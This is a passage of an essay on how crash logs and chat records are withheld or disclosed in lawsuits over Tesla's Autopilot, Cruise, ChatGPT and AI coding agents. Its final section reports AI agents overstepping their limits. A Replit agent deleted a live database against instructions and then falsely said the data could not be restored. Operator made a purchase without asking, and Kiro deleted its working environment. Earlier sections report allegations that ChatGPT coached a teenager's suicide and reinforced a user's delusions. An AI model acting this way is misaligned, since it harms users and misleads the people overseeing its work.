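The developer's incentive changes if a court is willing to decide on silence alone. With 20% of logs lost, all 440 claimants would then meet the more-likely-than-not standard and recover their full losses, costing the developer $26.4 million. The developer would have good reason to keep every log, since it would then owe only $18 million. But if more than 43% of logs were lost, every claimant would fail and the developer would pay nothing. Courts also limit when they will draw an inference from silence, which weakens the incentive to preserve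 logs.

Forcing the defendant to reveal its evidence removes the guesswork. In a model by Sobel, which Daughety and Reinganum also describe, compulsory disclosure always reduces the chance of a trial and makes the claimant better off and the defendant worse off. In Schrag's model, however, early settlement becomes more likely when a judge limits the claimant's search for evidence. A court that judged itself by how quickly cases settled could therefore favour the side that holds the logs.

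In the AI and software cases that Cen and colleagues examined, access to evidence frequently determined whether a claim could proceed at all. When court-ordered disclosure revealed clear flaws, the parties often settled. Claimants needed the developer's information to justify asking for it, a problem Cen and colleagues call a "Catch-22". However, the researchers selected cases to identify recurring arguments, so their findings cannot show how common these patterns are across all claims.

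### Pressure to disclose

The hypothetical developer faces no consequences beyond the claims themselves. Real developers also have reputations to protect, answer to regulators, face repeated lawsuits and employ people who may talk, all of which make concealment riskier.

Reputation works best when people notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in laboratory experiments. Players with private information disclosed it only when it was favourable, and many of the players on the other side underestimated how bad the withheld information was unless they received repeated feedback. An insurer that handles thousands of crashes gets such feedback, but someone who makes one claim in a lifetime does not. Even investors can make this mistake. *The Dog that Did Not Bark*, a study of stock prices and company forecasts,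 argues that companies face less pressure to disclose when prices don't fully reflect the bad news that silence implies.

AI developers' general disclosure record also shows little sign of unravelling. *Silent Revision* (2026) reports that transparency improved at first and then declined, citing the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores what developers disclose. Developers may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists protecting intellectual property and improving security among the reasons for withholding details of training data. Those reasons are weaker for withholding the log of a single crash, particularly if only the claimant's expert would see it.

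Repeated cases help claimants because evidence from one case can support the next. Cen and colleagues describe how a court ordered the release of the code for FST, a DNA-analysis program. An audit found a design choice that experts later showed could overstate the likelihood of guilt. The defence in a later New Jersey case, State v. Pickett, used that history to obtain the code for a similar program, TrueAllele. This was unusual, since courts refused access in 21 of the 24 disputes over TrueAllele's code.

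Claimants can also share costs. In the invented example, two people who split the $25,000 equally would each have a claim worth $5,500, even at the starting chance of 30%. But Daughety and Reinganum explain that a defendant can settle confidentially with the first claimant, which leaves later claimants with nobody to join and may keep them from learning about the evidence. The defendant can also pay off enough members of a group that the rest can no longer afford to continue.

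Whistleblowers and regulators can expose a hidden log, and a company caught hiding one may owe more than if it had disclosed the log. *Damages and Materiality* (2024) models this trade-off for companies that withhold bad news from investors and risk a larger damages settlement later. At 80% survival in the invented example, hiding a damaging log saves the developer about $19,100, because the claim settles for $15,900 instead of $35,000. If outsiders discovered one hidden log in 20, the extra penalty would have to exceed about $380,000 per discovery to make hiding logs unprofitable.

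Larger penalties for the underlying failure can discourage disclosure, because they increase what a developer saves by hiding the failure. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) warned that developers may have strong reasons to suppress information about risks unless the law protects those who share it. Such protection would need careful limits, because if it also shielded developers from claims by injured people, those people could have better evidence but no right to use it against the developer.

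This pressure does not help claimants who have never heard of the log. Unlike Grossman's buyers, who knew that the seller had counted the apples, they have no reason to find the developer's silence suspicious. In the example, they would still put the chance of a defect at 30% and decide not to sue. If half of the 440 claimants at 80% survival did not know about the log, the developer's settlement bill would fall from $7 million to $3.5 million. Sending every claimant a list of the records the developer normally keeps would cost very little by comparison.

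## Manufacturers investigating crashes of their own vehicles

A carmaker that says it has no data about a crash is hard to contradict, because the claimant usually has nowhere else to look. In Benavides v. Tesla, a lawsuit over a fatal crash in Florida, the claimants found another copy, and it emerged that Tesla had held the data for more than five years. The public trial left a detailed account of how the police, the claimants and Tesla each searched for the evidence.

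### The crash in Key Largo

On the evening of April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving home from his office in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* recounts that he was on a call with an airline when he dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction at about 62 mph in a 45 mph zone and hit a Chevrolet Tahoe parked on the far side. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both had been standing next to the Tahoe.

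Tesla's instructions told drivers to use Autopilot only on divided highways without stop signs or cross traffic, but the software let them turn it on elsewhere. If a driver kept ignoring warnings to pay attention, the car switched Autopilot off, a penalty known as a strikeout. The driver could get it back by shifting into park and then back into drive. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the drive that ended in the crash.

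Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon argued that Tesla should have kept Autopilot off such roads and done more to make drivers watch the road. Tesla blamed only McGee, who admitted he had been distracted and settled with the claimants separately.

### Five years without the data

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot" of video and data and marked its own copy for deletion.

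Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol, who was investigating the death, knew nothing about this. According to trial testimony quoted in Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, he asked a Tesla lawyer whether he needed a subpoena to get the crash data. The lawyer said that a letter would be enough and told him what to put in it. Tesla then sent a copy of the owner's manual and data from the car's entertainment system, including call logs.

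In June 2019 Riso took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service center, in a visit the lawyer had arranged. One ran the central touchscreen, and the other ran Autopilot and still contained the snapshot. Thadani and Siddiqui report that a technician plugged the touchscreen computer into another Tesla, copied some files to a thumb drive and told Riso that the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence that contradicted it, and acknowledged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit. Alan Moore, a forensic engineer who testified for the claimants, said that switching on the Autopilot computer could start a software update and put the snapshot at risk.

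The family sued in 2021 and Angulo in 2022. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes what followed. Starting in May 2023, the claimants asked for the crash data and for an augmented video, which Tesla can make from a snapshot to show what the car detected and planned to do. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but no snapshot. It said it had searched its indexes for the ID numbers of the car's Autopilot computer and of the trip. Neither search found anything, so Tesla concluded that the car had never sent the snapshot.

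In March 2024 a magistrate judge told Tesla to hand over any further logs and video that existed, but the two sides could not agree on the wording of a written order. Tesla told the court in May that it had no more log data. The claimants prepared to go to trial without the snapshot.

That summer, as a last attempt, they obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them all along. They also consulted a self-described hacker, known online as greentheonly, who had spent years taking Autopilot computers apart and copying their data. He told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla proposed turning on the Autopilot computer to see what it contained, and that he would have given the same advice if he had wanted to destroy the evidence. The two sides eventually agreed to let him work from a copy of the computer's memory. In October 2024, he opened the copy on his laptop and within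 minutes found data marked for deletion, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers from the start.

### What the data showed

The specialist used the recovered files to make the augmented video Tesla had said it could not produce. In the version the jury saw, the car detected a vehicle about 170 feet ahead and then a pedestrian about 116 feet ahead, but kept planning a path straight through the parked Tahoe. At 62 mph, those detections came roughly 1.9 and 1.3 seconds before impact. The claimants also said radar data showed the car detecting the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, nearly four seconds before impact.

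According to Electrek's account of the trial, Moore found no record of an alert for McGee to take over immediately, although the car's software could issue one. The map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, but Autopilot had stayed on. The claimants saw this as evidence that the car had the information it needed but did not respond to it.

Tesla drew the opposite conclusion from the same video. Its lawyer, Joel Smith, told the jury that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. McGee was also pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. In a motion after the trial, Tesla (2025) argued that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

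Two seconds is very little time to stop from 62 mph, but a driver looking ahead could have seen the stop sign and the flashing red light before the software detected the Tahoe. The data therefore supports both Tesla's point that McGee caused the crash and the claimants' point that Autopilot was running on a road where Tesla knew it should not be used. Tesla's arguments about McGee do little to rebut the claimants' point.

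### Concealment or clumsiness

The claimants believed that Tesla had hidden the snapshot on purpose. They pointed to the dictated letter, the service-center visit and the years of denials, and alleged that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the file from its servers. Their lead lawyer, Brett Schreiber, told the jury that Tesla had used the snapshot in its own analysis of the crash. Another of their lawyers, Adam Boumel, said there was "too much going on here" for the concealment to be anything but intentional.

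A manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database, according to Thadani and Siddiqui. A summary of trial coverage by the legal news service Law360 adds that the manager thought the data had probably been deleted or moved by accident, but could not say how or why.

Tesla said it had made an honest mistake. Smith called the company "clumsy" and described a "perfect storm" of errors. He told the jury that Tesla would "never think about hiding" the snapshot, because it helped the defense. His argument is weakened by the fact that Tesla had not taken this view of the snapshot before the claimants found it.

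Judge Beth Bloom ruled on the dispute in April 2025, three months before the trial. She wrote that Tesla could have searched more thoroughly and taken more care to preserve data, but she did not find enough evidence that it had meant to withhold or destroy anything. She called its conduct a "negligent failure". The claimants had asked her either to decide the whole case in their favor or to treat the car as defective without further proof. She refused both requests, partly because the claimants had obtained the data in time for trial. She ordered Tesla to pay the legal and expert fees they incurred in getting the snapshot and making the video.

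Tesla said in a later motion that the court had found "no coverup", but the court held only that the claimants had not proved one. Electrek's headline claim that Tesla "lied" goes too far in the other direction.

Even if Tesla's account is true, the case is evidence against letting a manufacturer search for its own evidence unchecked. The claimants got the same wrong answer a dishonest company would have given them. Tesla's conflict of interest matters even without bad faith, because a company whose first search finds nothing has little reason to try a second method when the missing file might help the other side. The claimants did have a reason, and they persisted for another year and recovered the file from a damaged computer.

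In a separate Florida lawsuit, over a 2021 crash in Coral Gables, a judge did find in October 2025 that Tesla had acted willfully or with deliberate disregard for two orders issued in 2023. CleanTechnica (2025) reports that Tesla had handed over about 5,200 pages that March without the testing documents the claimants had requested, and then 123,000 pages in July. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* attributes an October 2025 finding of willful violations to the judge in Benavides, apparently by confusing the two cases.

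### The verdict and the appeal

According to Electrek's *Tesla is facing up to $14.5 billion in lawsuits*, Tesla rejected an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. It lost much more at trial. On the claimants' side, Angulo and Benavides Leon's sister told Thadani and Siddiqui that they had refused "a lot of money" from Tesla in a confidential settlement because they wanted the public to know how the company had treated them.

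Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025) reports that the jury returned a $243 million verdict against Tesla on August 1, 2025. The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It put the claimants' losses at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million. The remaining $200 million of the verdict was punitive damages.

Tesla argued in its motion that the dispute over the data had swayed the jury. Three witnesses testified only about that dispute. After they testified, Judge Bloom ruled that Tesla's handling of the data could not justify punitive damages, but she let the claimants' lawyers argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt". Tesla also quoted Mary Cummings, an expert witness for the claimants, who had told the press that the jury saw the punitive damages as a response to a cover-up. Cummings was not on the jury, and the jury's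 reasons are not public. If Tesla is right that the dispute swayed the jury, the lost snapshot cost it far more at trial than the fees it had to repay.

Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending.

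On July 9, 2026, several outside parties filed briefs supporting Tesla. The Chamber and other business groups objected to a legal duty to install features that are not standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla's conduct was not reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to throw out the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the claimants' losses, which would reduce them to about $128 million.

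### What Cruise told regulators

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, had the data on its crash from the start but got into trouble over how it described that data. On October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her too, then stopped. Its software mistook the collision for a side impact, so the taxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

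Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and played video of the crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles later said that the footage it saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the full video. The department suspended the company's driverless permits on October 24, citing safety and saying Cruise had misrepresented how its vehicles performed.

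Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what had happened and published the firm's report in January 2024. The lawyers found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the meetings with regulators. Staff had planned to rely on the video to show the dragging, so they did not mention it, and a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly. Cruise also left the dragging out of its statements to the press. The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but they did not find that anyone had intended to deceive the regulators.

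Prosecutors described Cruise's conduct more harshly. In November 2024 the US Department of Justice announced that Cruise had admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation. The report, sent to the national road-safety regulator, described the collision but left out the dragging. Cruise agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine, and prosecutors agreed to drop the charge if the company met certain conditions. Cruise had already agreed to pay the road-safety regulator $1.5 million and California's utilities commission $112,500.

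Cruise commissioned Quinn Emanuel's review of its own conduct, which is an obvious weakness, and the review was gentler on the question of intent than Cruise's later admission. It still embarrassed Cruise and made public many details that would otherwise have stayed private. The fines came to about $2.1 million, a small sum for a company of Cruise's size. Losing its permits and the trust of regulators hurt it far more, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

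### The crash in Katy, Texas

Independent investigators can also make findings that favor a manufacturer. On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, near Houston, and crashed through the front wall of a house. It killed Martha Avila, 76, who was standing in the front room, and injured her son-in-law. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been on. *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot* (Stan, 2026) reports that the family sued the driver and Tesla within a week, seeking more than $1 million plus punitive damages. The sheriff's office found no evidence of a mechanical malfunction.

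The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, later found that the driver had fully pressed the accelerator. According to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*, this "overrode" Autopilot. The driver may have been right that the system was on, but it was no longer controlling the car's speed.

A driver facing a lawsuit has as much reason to blame the software as the manufacturer has to blame the driver. If only Tesla had reported that the accelerator was fully pressed, the family would have had good reason to doubt it after Benavides. The safety board had no money at stake, so its finding supports Tesla more credibly than the company's own statement would.

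A finding about which pedal the driver was pressing does not end the lawsuit, because a court still has to decide whether the manufacturer should have designed the car differently. McGee was also overriding part of Autopilot with his foot, but the jury assigned a third of the fault to Tesla.

### Publishing a driver's data

Some manufacturers publish their evidence before an investigation or lawsuit is over. In March 2018 Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died when his Tesla hit a concrete highway barrier in California with Autopilot on. Within days Tesla wrote on its blog that the car had detected no hands on the wheel for six seconds before the crash, and that Huang had received warnings earlier in the drive. The safety board, which was still investigating, removed Tesla from its formal role in the inquiry for releasing information early. Tesla's point was defensible, since Huang had been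 playing a game on his phone, but his family could not respond with data of their own. They settled with Tesla just before trial.

In February 2021, a Tesla carrying Zhang Yazhou and her family crashed in Henan province, China, with her father driving. She blamed the brakes and demanded the car's data. Police held her father responsible for following too closely. That April she climbed onto a display car at the Shanghai auto show, wearing a T-shirt that read "brake failure", and video of the protest spread widely. Days later Tesla gave a Chinese newspaper the data from the last minute before the crash. According to Tesla, the car was traveling at 118.5 km/h when the driver last pressed the brake, and the brakes had slowed it to 48.5 km/h by the time of the collision.

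Zhang's husband complained that Tesla had violated the family's privacy. Tesla could hardly answer a public accusation that its cars were deadly without describing how this one had been driven. But Tesla chose which minute of data to publish and which measurements to include, and the family had no independent copy to check them against. Tesla later sued Zhang for defamation, and in 2024 a Shanghai court ordered her to apologize and pay about $23,000. A customer who demands data from a manufacturer therefore risks having it published in a newspaper before she receives it, and being sued for what she says in the meantime.

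Publishing crash data can also produce evidence against the manufacturer. In March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing three university students. Xiaomi gave the car's data to the police and published a timeline. The car was traveling at 116 km/h with driver assistance on when it warned of an obstacle. The driver took over, and the car hit the barrier a few seconds later at about 97 km/h. The timeline helped Xiaomi by showing that a person was in control at impact, but it also showed how little time the driver had to react after the warning.

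### Cases that settle

Few Autopilot lawsuits end with a public finding. Thadani and Siddiqui reported that by August 2025 Tesla had won two trials over alleged design flaws, one involving a driver who had been drinking, and had settled at least four other cases before trial. After the Benavides verdict, Electrek counted at least four more settlements by the spring of 2026, including one over the death of a California teenager. Counting Benavides, that makes at least eight settlements to three verdicts, and others have followed.

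Genesis Giovanni Mendoza Martinez died in 2023 when his Tesla Model S hit a fire truck on a California highway. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* reports that data from the wreck showed that Autopilot had been on about 12 minutes before the crash. Tesla said that he had ignored its warnings. A judge allowed the lawsuit over his death to go to a jury, but Tesla settled on confidential terms, so no court will decide whether Autopilot was at fault.

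The facts of a crash can become public even if the case is settled. In 2023, a Tesla using Full Self-Driving hit and killed Johna Story on an Arizona highway, where she had left her vehicle to direct traffic around an earlier crash caused by sun glare. Claims Journal reports that her daughter settled on undisclosed terms, but that journalists had already reconstructed the crash, partly from videos and photos obtained through public-records requests. The road-safety regulator also continued its investigation. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not detect that glare or similar conditions were impairing its cameras until immediately before impact.

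A settlement is not an admission of fault. Tesla might pay to avoid damaging evidence, an unpredictable jury or months of legal fees, and a family might accept because it needs the money or wants the case to be over. Benavides could easily have ended in a settlement too. It became public because the police had kept a damaged computer for five years and the claimants refused a confidential offer.

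The case proves that a manufacturer can hold the crucial record of a death and tell the family that it has none, but it cannot show how often this happens. That would require knowing how many claimants asked Tesla for a snapshot, how many were told none existed, and how many of those answers were wrong. Tesla could count the first two from its own files and publish the totals without revealing the terms of any settlement. Counting the third would require someone to search again for the snapshots Tesla said did not exist.

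## Claims about chatbots and AI agents

A family that sues over a chatbot often starts with better evidence than the Benavides family had, because the conversation may still be on the user's phone. A copy of the conversation is sometimes enough to prove the claim. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The passenger had a screenshot of the answer, and the tribunal ruled for him without any information from the airline about how the chatbot worked.

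A transcript resolves much less of the dispute when the claim is that a conversation contributed to a death. The family has to show that the product was defective or the company was careless. That may depend on records that only the developer has, which could show whether safety software flagged the conversation, whether an employee read it, and how the same version of the model answered other people in a similar state. Causation is also harder to prove than in a car crash, because a car's log can show whether the software was steering, but no log shows why a person acted on what they read.

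### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from Orange County, California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and printed more than 3,000 pages. They sued OpenAI that August, alleging that the chatbot had coached him in planning his death. Their *First Amended Complaint* contains claims of defective design, failure to warn and negligence against the company.

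According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the parents also alleged that OpenAI could have flagged messages for human review and stopped dangerous conversations, as it did when users asked for copyrighted material. The complaint also alleged that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm. If so, the important question is what OpenAI did about the flags, which the 3,000 pages can't show.

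OpenAI replied in November 2025 that a "full reading of his chat history" showed that ChatGPT had not caused the teenager's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that, by the company's count, the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also said he had told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. The company accused his parents of quoting selectively and filed the transcripts under seal because they were sensitive, so the court can check what each side selected but the public can't. Even if the chatbot did direct him to help that often, this would not excuse any message it may have sent that helped him plan his suicide.

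The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had also asked Adam's family for a list of people who attended his memorial, along with any photographs, videos and eulogies. A defendant that blames other causes needs to know about the rest of a person's life, but families who expect such requests may decide not to sue.

### The estate of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. First County Bank, the executor of her estate, sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. The bank alleged that ChatGPT had reinforced Soelberg's delusion that his mother was conspiring against him, partly by telling him that her printer was a surveillance device.

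Adams had never used ChatGPT. Her estate had only the conversations that her son had chosen to publish, in several hours of videos of him scrolling through them. *OpenAI, Microsoft face wrongful death lawsuit over ‘paranoid delusions’* (Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay, 2025) reports that the published conversations include no specific discussion of him killing himself or her. According to the lawsuit, OpenAI declined to give the estate the full history. The company's public statement called the deaths heartbreaking but did not address the allegations or give a reason for refusing.

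The unpublished conversations could help either side. The lawsuit claims that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg see a mental health professional, but nobody can establish that from a partial record. OpenAI still held the logs when the estate's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations* (2025) that they "promise to document that pattern in detail", so he was predicting what they would show.

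Edelson also represents the Raines, and about two weeks earlier OpenAI had told the court in their case that the full history was what mattered. The two positions may be consistent, since the Raines were suing on behalf of their son, the user, and already had his conversations, whereas Adams's estate was asking for someone else's. Still, in both cases OpenAI could read all the conversations before deciding what to say about them.

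Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court over his suicide. In April 2026, a judge refused to pause that case while state courts handled litigation over his mother's death, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). An account holder's estate may have a stronger claim to his conversations than his victim's estate does, although both estates need the same conversations.

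### One judge for many families

In February 2026 a California judge ordered that 12 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raine and Adams cases, be managed together. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. Until then nobody could file a motion to force disclosure, although both sides still had to discuss outstanding requests in good faith. OpenAI supported the arrangement. The Raines, who had sued first and had the most to lose from a delay, opposed it, as did First County Bank.

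Coordination does reduce one of the developer's advantages. The families who asked for it said their cases involved the same version of the same product, and they expected to search terabytes of data. Together they can share the cost of that search and compare the responses ChatGPT gave each of them. In August 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

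In December 2026, families suing OpenAI over deaths still didn't know whether the company would be held legally responsible. Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died, told KQED in *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his son's sessions with ChatGPT. He believes the chatbot convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer. Habib can examine his son's chats, but he can't find out whether ChatGPT influenced other teenagers in the same way.

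State governments have more power to investigate. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight suits that state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on a single day in October 2026.

### What OpenAI knew about dangerous users

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, but she opened another. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do about her first account. A copy of her conversations would not have included that debate. OpenAI did not alert the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town.

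Survivors, victims' families and the provincial government are suing OpenAI for negligence. By late 2026 the plaintiffs had her chat logs, and OpenAI was trying to keep the public from reading them. It cited British Columbia's privacy law, the continuing police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts disclosure of users' electronic communications.

Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three grounds on December 3. As CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports, she noted that the police had not asked for secrecy and the province opposed it. Nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest in more than a month, and OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act covered ChatGPT. She ordered the release of the logs on December 8, except for conversations about weapons and explosives.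 She refused the plaintiffs' request to remove sexual content because how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor is a central issue in the case.

Privacy is a weak reason for secrecy when the user is dead and only the defendant raises it, but a stronger one when an opponent in a lawsuit wants a living person's chats. In June 2026 a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a ChatGPT user's records because they contained legal research for a lawsuit, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026).

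OpenAI's internal records are also relevant to its defence in a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The company argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. The question of duty is for the court, but what OpenAI could have known depends largely on its own flags and reviews.

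Claimants may need OpenAI's records even to confirm that it has obeyed a court order. In April 2026 a woman sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled her ex-boyfriend's delusions about her and helped him harass her. In *Doe OpenAI Ex Parte Application for TRO 4.10.2026* (2026), she asked the court to keep him off OpenAI's products and make the company check that he had not opened new accounts. A judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). If he opened another account, as Van Rootselaar did, she would probably have no way of knowing unless OpenAI told her.

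### The New York Times and other people's chats

Courts have examined the privacy of other users' chats most closely in the copyright case that The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI. The publishers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced their work for ordinary users.

The first dispute was over deletion. OpenAI normally erased a conversation within 30 days after the user deleted it. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The publishers had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were more likely to delete their chats. If so, the surviving logs would make infringement look rarer than it was. OpenAI objected that the order forced it to break its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. Both points were sound. The duty to save new logs ended that September,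 but OpenAI had to keep what it had already saved.

The second dispute was about which logs OpenAI would hand over. The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations, and OpenAI offered a random sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to run its own search of the sample and produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' work. It said that 99.99% of the sample was irrelevant, which would leave about 2,000 conversations.

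Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs in November 2025. The following month, eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reported that she had refused to reconsider. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026. According to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*, he relied on three protections for users: the limited sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the logs.

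OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people's chats. But an analysis in National Law Review points out that when one side controls the search, the other can't check that it is complete or test a different theory. Tesla's failed search in Benavides shows how serious that problem can be. The apparently irrelevant chats also matter because they are needed to work out how common infringement is. Two thousand infringing conversations would be 0.01% of a sample of 20 million but 40% of a sample of 5,000.

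The protections have gaps. Techdirt's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats* (2025) objected that nobody had asked or notified the users, and doubted that anonymisation would keep the chats private. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, jobs and home towns, and those details can identify someone without a name. The law firm Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how thoroughly OpenAI removed identifying information. The publishers' evidence is also incomplete, because the sample left out deleted chats, temporary chats and business customers' chats. As a result, the publishers could not use it to test their suspicion about what users delete.

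When the plaintiffs sought more logs in February 2026, OpenAI accused them of spinning a "false narrative" (Whitford, 2026, *OpenAI disputes ‘false narrative’ aimed at expanded ChatGPT discovery in US*). In March, a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over tens of millions of logs and an executive's personal journal (Schliep, 2026, *OpenAI Must Produce Chat Logs, Exec Diary In Copyright MDL*). OpenAI also faces a proposed class action alleging that it lets "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If that is true, OpenAI can hardly argue that no outsider should ever read users' chats, although a contractor is less threatening to most users than a newspaper's lawyers.

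Few grieving families could afford a fight like this. They could instead ask for totals, such as how many conversations OpenAI's software flagged for self-harm at a given level and how many of those an employee read. Totals would not reveal what anyone wrote, but the families would have to trust OpenAI to count correctly.

### When an agent deletes data or spends money

Users of AI agents can often prove a loss without the developer's help. In February 2025, a Washington Post columnist asked OpenAI's agent, Operator, to find cheap eggs. It bought a dozen for $31.43, including delivery and fees, without asking him first. The receipt showed what had happened, and OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguard had failed. Users have a harder time finding out why an agent failed or how often it fails.

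In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the business network SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. He had told the agent to change nothing without permission, but it deleted a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on X within days. He called the deletion "unacceptable", promised Lemkin a refund and said Replit would investigate. He also announced that Replit had begun to separate test databases from live ones, so that an agent working on an app could not touch real data. This quick and useful response supports the argument that developers are best placed to fix what went wrong.

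Lemkin had posted screenshots throughout, so outsiders could read his instructions and the agent's replies, but they could not see Replit's internal logs. The agent had admitted fault and said that it "panicked", but a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is poor evidence, particularly when the agent had just been wrong about the backup. Masad did not say in his post how many other customers had lost data in the same way, or how much Lemkin would get back. Replit also chose what to compensate. A refund returns what a customer paid for the service, which may be far less than a lost database is worth.

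In February 2026, Amazon blamed "user error" for an interruption that the Financial Times had linked to Kiro, the company's coding agent. The newspaper had reported that engineers at Amazon's cloud business let Kiro make changes to a system in December 2025. According to its unnamed sources, Kiro decided to delete and recreate the environment it was working in, which caused a 13-hour interruption. Amazon replied that the error was an engineer having broader permissions than intended, and that any other tool could have caused the same problem. It said that the interruption affected one service in one region of China and that no customers had contacted the company about it.

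Both explanations could be true, since the agent could delete the environment only because someone had given it too much access. But the choice between them matters for claims, because if a customer's agent did the same thing, blaming "user error" would put the loss on the customer. Outsiders had only the accounts of Amazon and anonymous employees, and Amazon did not publish the logs that might have recorded what Kiro proposed and what the engineer approved.

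Customers with enough records of their own are better able to investigate problems themselves. In early 2026 users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that its work had become worse. Stella Laurenzo, who leads an AI software team at the chipmaker AMD, analysed nearly 7,000 of her team's sessions and reported in April that the agent was reading less code before changing it. Later that month Anthropic published its own investigation and attributed the problems to three changes it had made to the product since March. One change introduced a bug that made the agent forget its earlier reasoning and probably used up customers' paid allowances faster.

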